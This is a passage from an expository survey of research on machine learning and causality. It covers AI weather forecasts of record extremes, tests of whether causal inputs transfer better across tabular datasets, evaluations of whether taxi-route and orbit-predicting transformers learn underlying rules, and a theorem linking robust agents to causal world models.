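The dispute led some of its participants, including the first author of the original finding, to work together on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third learned model, Aurora, on records in 2022. The researchers started all four models from the same analysis and judged their forecasts against it. The table, calculated from the paper's rates, shows each model's results per 100 records that occurred, over forecasts one to ten days ahead.

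| Model | Heat: caught / false alarms | Cold: caught / false alarms | Wind: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

HRES correctly predicts the most records and also produces the most false alarms. For heat, it predicts about one and a half times as many records as occur. As in the original study, HRES came first at nearly every lead time when scored only on observed records, but that score excludes false alarms.

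The researchers then used a threshold-weighted version of squared error that penalizes both misses and false alarms. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C gets a penalty of 1 when the temperature reaches 41 °C, while a forecast of 41 °C gets a penalty of 3 when it reaches only 39 °C. On this score, HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times, and false alarms made up between 65% and 86% of its total penalty. On the threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration, which is less sensitive to the balance of misses and false alarms, HRES did best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones.

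The three-to-one penalty comes from the mathematics of squared error and doesn't reflect the harm heatwaves do. A health service might well prefer the opposite weighting. Going by the table, if a city acts whenever the forecast passes the record, HRES is a better choice than Aurora for heat if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. HRES misses 26 fewer records per 100 but raises 88 more false alarms. For cold and wind, the threshold ratio is about two.

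But if Aurora tends to be too cool on hot days, the city can issue a warning when the forecast is still a degree below the record. This works only if Aurora's higher forecasts precede hotter days, a property statisticians call discrimination. Miscalibration is a systematic error in the forecast values, which the city can correct using past outcomes. When Biegert and colleagues divided the threshold-weighted squared error into these parts, discrimination was similar across the models, though lowest for Pangu-Weather. The differences in ranking came mainly from miscalibration.

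This is somewhat unfair to the physics-based forecast. The analysis counts a forecast as calibrated if it equals the average of what follows, but HRES gives one possible course of the weather, so even a perfect random draw from the possible courses would count as miscalibrated. On the other hand, judging every forecast against the HRES analysis probably favours HRES slightly, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge. They also fitted the recalibration to the same year they tested, so the result doesn't show how well a forecaster could correct the values in advance.

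### What survives of the original claim

Zhang and colleagues' basic observation has held up in another year. Single-valued learned forecasts, taken at face value, predict too few records, and anyone who issues warnings only when GraphCast or Aurora forecasts a record will miss most of them. The evidence is strongest for wind, where the learned models predicted between 4 and 10 of every 100 records and HRES predicted 38. HRES also had smaller errors on observed wind records, whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

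Even for wind, the cause is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues counted 53,345 wind records for 2020 in ERA5 and 338,235 in the HRES analysis, both measured against earlier ERA5 extremes. Much of that difference probably comes from the HRES analysis's finer grid rather than from unprecedented storms. The HRES forecast uses the same fine grid, so it can predict many of these "records" without extrapolating.

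The evidence does not support the general claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond their training records because they lack physics. Their errors grow as events exceed the record by a wider margin, but that does not establish the claim, and the temperature rankings depend on the reference used. Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and Engelke's team suspected that learned ensembles would have similar limits. Two teams found that learned ensembles forecast heat better than the physics-based ensemble, although both studied only 2022. For wind, the advantage was smaller and disappeared for some models at long lead times.

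Although the learned ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble, neither team showed that they forecast unprecedented heat as well as familiar heat. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend testing for such limits by removing extreme events from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. The learned ensembles in these comparisons also still relied partly on physics, because they started each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere that ECMWF had produced with a physics-based model.

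## Tests of whether causal features transfer better across tabular datasets

Weather forecasters have equations for how the atmosphere changes, but nobody has such equations for who will develop diabetes, lose a job or vote. For outcomes like these, researchers have proposed a more modest use of causal knowledge, fitting an ordinary model using only inputs that cause the outcome. They expect this model to predict better in a new environment than one that uses every available input. Tabular data suit a test of this idea because each column holds one named fact about each case, and researchers can choose which columns the model uses.

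### The invariance argument

The case for causal inputs rests on three premises:

1. Given all of an outcome's direct causes, the probability of the outcome stays the same when an intervention changes any variable except the outcome itself.
2. The model's inputs include all the direct causes.
3. The new environment differs from the old one only through interventions on the inputs, so the causes still produce the outcome in the same way.

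If all three hold, a relation fitted to the direct causes in one environment is still correct in the next. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), state that no predictor then has a smaller worst-case error than the causal one over all possible interventions on the inputs, however large. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so a predictor that uses a marker can still win in a milder environment, as the marker rule in the earlier invented example did until the marker's agreement with the outcome fell below 80%.

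A model's accuracy can change between datasets even if the relation it learned between the features and the outcome is correct in both. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of people a 5% risk and another a 40% risk, and predicts "no" for everyone because both risks are below 50%. It is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its accuracy falls in a town where the second group is a larger share of the population.

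### Finding causes by looking for stable relations

The same premises suggest a way to find causes in data. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published it in 2016 as invariant causal prediction (ICP), which has four steps:

1. Collect data from several environments.
2. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the outcome's relation to that subset is the same in all the environments.
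3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report only the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

If the premises hold, the full set of direct causes passes the test, so any input that appears in every subset that passes must be one of those causes. ICP can miss causes, but apart from statistical error it shouldn't select an input that isn't a cause.

Suppose the earlier cause agrees with the outcome in 80% of cases at each of two hospitals, while the marker agrees in 90% of cases at the first and 70% at the second. Every subset that contains the marker then fails. The cause alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because half the patients at each hospital have the outcome. These two subsets share no inputs, so ICP returns nothing. If instead the cause is present in 50% of patients at the first hospital and 70% at the second, the share of patients with the outcome is 50% at the first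 and 62% at the second. The empty subset then fails, and ICP returns the cause.

ICP therefore needs environments that differ in the causes themselves. According to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), ICP often returns nothing or only a few of the causes, because the environments are too alike or because hidden variables affect the outcome. Testing every subset also becomes impractical, since 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) avoids this search by training a model to represent each case so that the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

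### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some environments and measured accuracy in another not used in training.

The researchers sorted the inputs by hand, using published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. An input counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider "arguably causal" group added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, the strictly causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change how they eat after a diagnosis and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were "anti-causal", since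 diabetes raises the risk of both.

| Outcome to predict | New environment | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | people without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | different racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
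| Death in hospital | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Student's answer to an online exercise | different schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate in both the old and the new environments, within the margin of error. Models that used the wider group of causal inputs did at least as well as those that used only the strict group. In seven tasks, the models that used every input lost significantly less accuracy than the strictly causal models in the new environment. The strictly causal models had the smaller loss only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they made the same prediction for every patient.

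In the five tasks where some inputs were effects of the outcome, adding even these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment. Models that used only the effects did no better in the old environments than predicting the same outcome for everyone, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

The strict lists were short, so this is partly a test of having less information. The list for predicting hospital deaths kept only five of 7,491 inputs, and in seven tasks the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The wider lists kept more than half of the inputs in 13 of the 16 tasks, and models using them still didn't beat models using all the inputs, which suggests that missing information isn't the full explanation.

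Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task, in case they had misjudged which inputs were causes. The only subsets that clearly outperformed the full set came from the task about online exercises. All of them left out the skill that the exercise tests (rounding, for example), even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt can't explain this.

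Algorithms for finding causes in the data did no better. ICP classified at least one feature as a cause in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. The PC algorithm, an older causal discovery method, did so in 4 of 14. For unemployment, the features it selected included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of being unemployed. In the eight tasks with enough environments to use them, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the wider causal list.

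### Leaving out whole environments in image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reported a similar result for images. The researchers compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs and cartoons. They held out each environment in turn and trained on the others, using 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training, which minimises the total error regardless of which environment each image came from, was right for 67.0% of images in the held-out environments on average. IRM scored 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

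One of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits coloured so that the correlation between colour and label differs between environments. On this dataset, the result depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings, such as how heavily IRM penalises differences between environments.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
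| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM was nearly 12 points ahead only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the hidden environment, which a developer wouldn't have. Settings that rely on colour tend to score better on held-out images from the training environments, just as the marker rule scores better on a held-out test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the third row a valid comparison of methods, but it shows that IRM can avoid a harmful correlation if someone already knows which settings to use.

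Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the failures of domain generalization methods to the assumptions behind them. The theory usually requires many varied training environments or some knowledge of the new one. With only a few environments, nobody can check whether the conditions for success hold. A method that makes data from those few environments look alike may also discard information needed in the new one.

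### Causes whose relation to the outcome had changed

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) replies to Nastl and Hardt by examining three tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each input's relation to the outcome differed between environments. Many of the inputs listed as causes, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. For many inputs not listed as causes, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the inputs had been sorted wrongly or unmeasured variables also affected the outcomes. In both cases, a premise of the invariance argument had failed.

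This explains the result, but it doesn't help someone who has to build a predictor from such data. Place of birth may affect income through schooling, language and local employers, and few datasets record all of these. Machlanski and colleagues say that one can rarely claim to have included every cause. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. They add that even a real cause can have different effects in different places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

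To show when causal inputs do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data from the formula

outcome = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and a and b are fixed. They trained on data with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with every input won, and when s was −1, the model that used only x won.

Suppose there is one other input, a and b are both 1, and the inputs and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The full model's average squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal model's is 1 + s². The two are equal at s = 0.5, so leaving out the other input reduces the error only if that input's contribution falls by more than half.

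The formula also makes r a cause of the outcome, although Machlanski and colleagues call it non-causal. The experiment shows that inputs with a stable relation to the outcome are better than inputs whose relation reverses, but not that the stable inputs are the causes.

Real environments seem to contain some information about which inputs are causes. A later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses six real tabular datasets to test a method that looks for invariant relations. In four of them, the first ten inputs the method selected included more of Nastl and Hardt's causal inputs than those selected by a version without the invariance test, and in one the number was the same. These results do not show that the method predicts better in a new environment.

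### Benchmarks without a harmful correlation

Machlanski and colleagues also argue that a benchmark's environments may be too similar to reveal the advantage of causal inputs. They cite a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo on the need for a correlation to reverse between environments.

One way to check a benchmark for this is to compare how models rank in the old and new environments. In the invented example, guessing scores 50% and the rule based on the cause scores 80% in both environments, while the marker rule scores 90% in the old one. If the marker agrees with the outcome in 85% of new cases, the ranking stays the same, but if it agrees in only 30%, the marker rule falls from first to last.

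When higher accuracy in the old environment goes with higher accuracy in the new one across many different models, no correlation they use is unstable enough to change their ranking. A method designed to avoid unstable correlations then offers little benefit. Nastl and Hardt's tasks appear to be of this kind, since the models given every input were the most accurate in both environments. Comparing models this way can miss a harmful correlation if they all rely on it equally.

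Discarding every benchmark of this kind would be circular, because only those that favour causal methods would remain. Real systems do face moves between regions, schools and insurance groups, and in these 16 tasks such moves gave no reason to drop the non-causal inputs. The tasks are a poor guide to cases like the COVID-19 X-ray networks, where researchers had collected the data in a way that linked an image's source almost perfectly to the disease.

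Nastl and Hardt leave it to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed, and suggest two candidates. One is the pneumonia model, because sending asthmatics home would take away the care that had kept their death rate low. The other comes from Nestor and colleagues (2019), who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but it held up surprisingly well when the researchers grouped raw measurements into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one input. Nastl and Hardt see this as possible support for causal modelling, if the concepts reflect causal relationships, but the grouping only requires knowing which columns measure the same thing.

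### Dividing a loss between two groups

An example with two groups of patients shows how to work out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in the mix of cases and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients, share | 80% | 50% |
| Younger patients, error rate | 10% | 14% |
| Older patients, share | 20% | 50% |
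| Older patients, error rate | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 27% |

The overall error rate rises by 13 points, from 14% to 27%. If only the mix of groups had changed, the rate would have been 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The new mix therefore accounts for six points of the rise, and higher error rates within the groups account for the other seven.

The split depends on whether the error rates or the mix is changed first. Changing the error rates first gives an overall rate of 19.2%, which attributes 5.2 points to the error rates and 7.8 to the mix. Cai and colleagues' method, described earlier, avoids this choice by comparing the old and new relations on the kinds of cases that occur in both environments. The groups also have to be narrow enough. If the older patients in the new environment are much older than those in the old one, part of the apparent change in the relation is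 a change in the mix within that group.

Even a predictor that satisfied all three premises could lose the six points. Using only causal inputs could help with the other seven, but only if an unstable correlation is responsible for them. If an unmeasured cause is responsible, the developers may need more inputs instead of fewer. Cai and colleagues' employment model from West Virginia, for example, regained its accuracy in Maryland when they added education as an input.

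When environments differ only in their mix of cases, the best prediction for each kind of case is the same in all of them. Nastl and Hardt suggest this as one reason why models that used every input did so well. When a table has relatively few columns, standard methods often come close to the best possible prediction, which remains the best in the new environment.

### When causal knowledge pays off

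Kostin and colleagues calculate how large a shift has to be before it is better to leave out an unstable input. Their example predicts a measure of skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms:

outcome = first cause + second cause + noise,

each symptom = outcome + noise,

where each cause and each noise term has a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom are higher by an amount t. For the symptom, this comes on top of any increase due to the disease itself, as might happen if it looks different on another skin tone. The second symptom is related to the disease as before. The table gives the average squared error of models fitted to the old population.

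| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First cause only | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The model with all four inputs beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. A model with the causes and the stable symptom overtakes the four-input model at about 1.2. So for medium shifts, between these two values, knowing the causes helps only if we also know which symptom is stable.

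The last row shows what ICP would give if the training environments differed only in the first cause. The only input selected is a real cause, but the resulting predictor is the worst of the four because it omits the second cause, which has also changed. A predictor that uses only some of the causes can therefore do worse than one that uses every input.

Developers usually don't know t in advance, but they may have a few cases with known outcomes from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues' method fits one model to the old data for each candidate set of inputs. It then uses the new cases to choose or combine these models, or to fall back on a model fitted to the new cases alone. Apart from constants and a minimum that grows with the number of inputs, the number of new cases it needs is

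log(number of candidates) ÷ (difference in error between good and bad candidates).

They also prove that no method can reliably match the better of two candidates when there are too few new cases to detect the difference between them.

In their linear models, this difference grows with the square of the shift. A few new cases are enough to rule out the bad candidates after a large shift, while the model with every input is already the best after a small one. Medium shifts are the hardest. In their simulations of medium shifts, four new cases were too few to rule out the unstable models, and the method did worse than using only the stable inputs. With eight cases, its performance came closer to that of the stable inputs.

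Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate subsets. Nine inputs have 512 possible subsets, and narrowing these to two would divide the logarithm of the number of candidates by nine. But such knowledge may not be available. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others, no subset passed ICP's test, so they had to use all 512 as candidates. They attribute this result to the many unmeasured variables in the system.

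The proofs cover only linear models and squared error. With enough cases from the new environment, a model can be fitted to those cases alone, without a list of causes. This was enough in Elayan and colleagues' study of Swedish heart attack patients.

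## Route and orbit predictors tested for the rule behind their data

In the comparisons so far, people supplied the causal knowledge by writing equations or sorting a table's columns into causes and effects. A system might also learn a causal model from past cases. Researchers often call such a learned model of the system's surroundings a "world model", though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

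Researchers can check whether a network has learned the rule behind its data only if they know that rule exactly. A group based mainly at Harvard and MIT used a street map and the law of gravity as the rules. Both are causal models in the sense used here. A map shows where any turn at any corner leads, including turns that no driver in the records took. The law of gravity gives a planet's path after someone changes its speed or the mass of its sun.

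### Taxi routes without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started with the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The records don't contain the drivers' routes, so the researchers generated 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths (with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic) and 91 million random walks.

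The researchers wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid. Of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths, 97% were the shortest possible. Nearly 100% of each network's next directions were legal. A linear formula fitted to a network's internal activity identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. Earlier researchers had treated success on these last two checks as evidence that a network had learned the rules of a game.

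A simple game shows why checking one step at a time is not enough. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and names a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It has learned nothing about the board, but it makes no illegal moves until a column fills up.

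### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. On a regular grid, going north and then east leads to the same corner as going east and then north. Any series of turns that is legal after one route is also legal after the other, so a network that has learned the map should treat the two alike. The test has four steps:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination.
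2. Take two different routes to that intersection.
3. Find the continuations that the network accepts after each route, meaning that it gives every direction in them a probability above 1%.
4. Count the network as right if it accepts the same continuations after both.

A companion test uses pairs of routes that end in different places, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. The researchers measured how many of these differences the network reproduced, and how many of the differences it produced were real.

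| Trained on | Next direction legal | Same place treated alike | Real differences reproduced | Differences made that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The two networks trained on shortest paths were excellent at finding routes but did badly on both tests. The network trained on random walks could distinguish between different places, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different ones.

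### Detours

To test whether this mattered in use, the researchers imposed detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with a random legal one and let the network continue. They made sure a valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
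|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 directions. If the test routes were about as long, roughly a third of them would contain at least one detour at a 1% detour rate. Since 31% of routes failed at that rate, a single detour seems to have been enough to make a route fail in most cases. A held-out test would not have revealed this, because no route in the data contained a detour.

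The amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference between the networks. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had more than ten times as many routes and about 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest paths, yet it did no better. The type of route seems to matter more. Drivers on a shortest path never take a wrong turn, so their routes contain no examples of recovering from one. In a random walk, each turn is chosen by chance, like each patient's treatment in a randomised trial, so the data include what happens after turns that a sensible driver would avoid.

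The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced it into unexpected moves. Another network, trained on artificially generated games, still played almost perfectly legal games after such moves, and it also did well on the tests with equivalent and different positions.

Even the random-walk network had not learned a coherent map. The researchers drew the map implied by its routes, using an algorithm that kept to real streets wherever it could. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone would not explain these flaws.

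This network still found a valid route 97% of the time when a detour could occur at half of its steps. It needs only one valid continuation to reach a destination, while the test with two routes to the same corner compares many continuations. A system can therefore fail a strict test for the underlying rule and still handle a large change in conditions.

### Orbits predicted without the law of gravity

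In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

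In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned the force that produces them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position.

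The researchers then trained the network further on a small amount of new data and looked at how it filled in the rest. A few examples never determine a formula, so the answers to all other cases depend on what the learner already assumes. Someone who measures a force at two distances and draws an inverse-square curve through them is assuming Newton's law. The test works as follows:

1. Make up a quantity that depends only on a planet's true state, meaning its relative position and velocity and the masses involved.
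2. Train a copy of the network on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Record the copy's predictions for new orbits.
4. Repeat with other made-up quantities, 100 in all, starting from a fresh copy each time.

If the network works from the true state, every copy should give nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state, and should often give different predictions for orbits in very different states. The network did poorly on both tests compared with a simple model that received the true state directly.

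The researchers also trained the network to predict force. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others badly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One formula contained a mass but no distance. The same search did find Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to a simple model that had the true state.

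This comparison favours the simple model because it received the masses as inputs. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every system they tested. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on both masses. The formula was wrong again. It made the force proportional to m₁ ÷ eʳ, which falls with distance at the wrong rate and leaves out the other mass.

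Experiments with Othello suggest that such networks learn roughly as much about a system as their original task needs, instead of the rule behind it. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. It often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. Networks that scored better on the small-data test generally did better on new questions about the board, such as which colour had more pieces. This correlation comes from only five types of network, each with and without the original training.

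The orbit test measures how well the network adapts to a new question, not how well it predicts orbits in a changed solar system. An undisturbed planet stays on its ellipse, so the network didn't need a force law for any of its training data. It would need one to predict a planet's path after a passing star pulls it off course, but the simulated systems contained no such event.

The researchers also gave three large language models a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without identifying the numbers as forces. Newton's law appeared many times in the models' training text, but most of their force predictions for the remaining times were poor. The test was small, covering five solar systems, and used models from 2025.

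### Two past positions instead of a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had not learned the force, and changed the training to remove the causes. One cause was the encoding of positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned the arrangement of the bins only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute the distances on which the force depends.

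Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers solved this, but small errors built up as the network's predictions became its next inputs, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust to these errors. It then predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

Even so, it learned Kepler's ellipses and not Newton's force. The last change was to limit how much of the past it could use. For a short time step t, Newton's laws give approximately

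next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (force ÷ mass) × t².

Two past positions are therefore enough only for a system that works out the force. A network that can use 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues fitted linear formulas to the networks' internal activity to see which quantities they could read from it, and scored a perfect reading as 1.

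| | Uses last 2 positions | Uses last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Reading of the ellipse's shape | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | larger | smaller |

The network that represented the force predicted less accurately than the one that fitted a whole ellipse, because fitting a whole ellipse evens out small errors. A developer who chose between them by their accuracy on held-out orbits would pick the ellipse network, much as a held-out test favours a marker over a cause.

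This result shows that an ordinary network can learn a force from orbits, but people supplied part of the physics. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require two. In an unfamiliar field, nobody would know which limit to impose, and picking the one with the lowest prediction error would give the wrong answer. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network, by Lemos and colleagues, that also relied on known physics. It recovered the law of gravity from data after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

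The evidence that the network learned the force also comes from its internal activity, which is less direct evidence than a test of its behaviour. The taxi networks had passed a similar internal check before they failed on detours. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the small-data test, and they simplified the task to a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. They expect a network that computes forces to perform better in conditions unlike its training data, but they call this speculation.

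### Low regret under many interventions

The taxi and orbit networks did well in familiar conditions without learning the rule. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system that keeps doing well when conditions change must have learned an approximate causal model.

They measure how well a system does by its regret:

regret = expected score of the best possible decisions − expected score of the system's decisions.

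If the best possible diagnoses in a new ward would be right for 90% of patients and a system's are right for 87%, the system's regret there is three percentage points. Regret therefore accounts for some wards being harder than others.

The theorem says that if a system's regret stays below some small limit under every intervention in a wide set, an outsider can work out an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score, including hidden ones. Its errors shrink to zero as the limit does. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

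- The system's decision affects its score but not the variables that the score depends on. A diagnosis or a weather forecast fits this description, but a treatment changes the patient.
- The best decision depends on something the system can't observe. Otherwise, one rule would be best everywhere and the system would have nothing to adapt to.
- The set of interventions includes every way of changing a variable according to its own value, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount, as well as random mixtures of such changes.
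- The system can adjust its decisions to each intervention, for example because it gets a description of the change.
- The outsider knows the variables and the scoring rule. Each variable has a finite number of values, and the list leaves out no common cause.

There are exceptions, but only in environments whose probabilities and scores happen to balance exactly.

### A causal effect worked out from guesses

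The main step of the proof uses a mixture of two interventions. Suppose a system has to guess each day whether a street is flooded, and scores one point for each correct guess. It can't see the street or its drain. With probability q, someone floods the street from a hydrant; otherwise, they block the drain. The system is told q but not which intervention happened.

Call the expected score for guessing "flooded" minus that for guessing "dry" the advantage of "flooded". When the hydrant is open, the advantage is 1, because the street is certainly flooded. When the drain is blocked, it is an unknown number a. For the mixture, it is

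q × 1 + (1 − q) × a.

Suppose the system guesses "dry" when q is small and changes to "flooded" when q reaches 0.25. If it always makes the best guess, the two guesses must be equally good at that point, so

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × a = 0, which gives a = −1/3.

The advantage with the drain blocked is therefore minus one third of the advantage with the hydrant open. It also equals the chance of a flood minus the chance of a dry street, so blocking the drain leads to a flood one time in three.

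The outsider now repeats the procedure with someone clearing the drain instead of blocking it. If the system changes its guess at about 0.444, the advantage is −0.8 and the chance of a flood is 10%. Blocking the drain instead of clearing it therefore raises the chance from 10% to 33%. The outsider has learned this causal effect without observing the street, the drain or any past floods. For larger problems, the proof applies the same step to one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and works backwards through the chain of causes.

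An imperfect system gives a less accurate causal model. If it changes its guess at 0.30 instead of 0.25, the outsider will put the chance of a flood with a blocked drain at 29% instead of 33%. The system loses less than 0.07 points per guess from this mistake, so low regret keeps the error in the causal model small.

### Records that fit two causal models

The theorem also limits what a system can learn from observation alone. Suppose the city's records show that blocked drains and floods often occur together. Blocked drains may cause floods, or floodwater may wash leaves into the drains and block them. As with the fathers' heights, the records fit both explanations, so a system fitted only to them isn't guaranteed low regret when someone blocks a drain on a dry day.

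Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. Solving it takes further assumptions or data, such as records of days when workers cleared the drains on a fixed schedule. The system can receive such records passively, as long as something outside it varied the drains. The random walks in Manhattan were passive data of this kind, since the network only read them.

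A system trained on passive data won't necessarily fail when conditions change. A system without an approximate causal model must have high regret under at least one intervention in the theorem's set, but that set is enormous, and the system may never encounter the interventions under which it does badly. As long as nobody interferes with the drains, a blocked drain remains a good sign of a flood, whichever causes the other. In the 16 tabular tasks, models that used every input remained the most accurate in the new environments. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer kinds of change to contain a less complete causal model.

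It is hard to certify a real system with the theorem because its guarantee requires low regret across the whole set of interventions, and no hospital could test more than a few of them. Good results on those few would be evidence that the system has a causal model of only the variables they involve.

### Learned and written models

The proof holds regardless of how the system works or how its makers trained it, so a neural network could meet the condition just as a set of equations could. An experience-based system may therefore have learned a causal model without people writing one in.

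However, a learned model is harder to check than a written one, just as the pneumonia project's neural network was harder to check than its logistic regression. To reconstruct a causal model from a network's decisions, someone would have to see those decisions under a great many interventions. The theorem guarantees that the decisions contain the information, but not that anyone can find it in the network's internal activity. A written model can still be wrong. If an engineer draws the arrow between drains and floods the wrong way round, the model will give bad advice about clearing drains, but the mistake will be visible.

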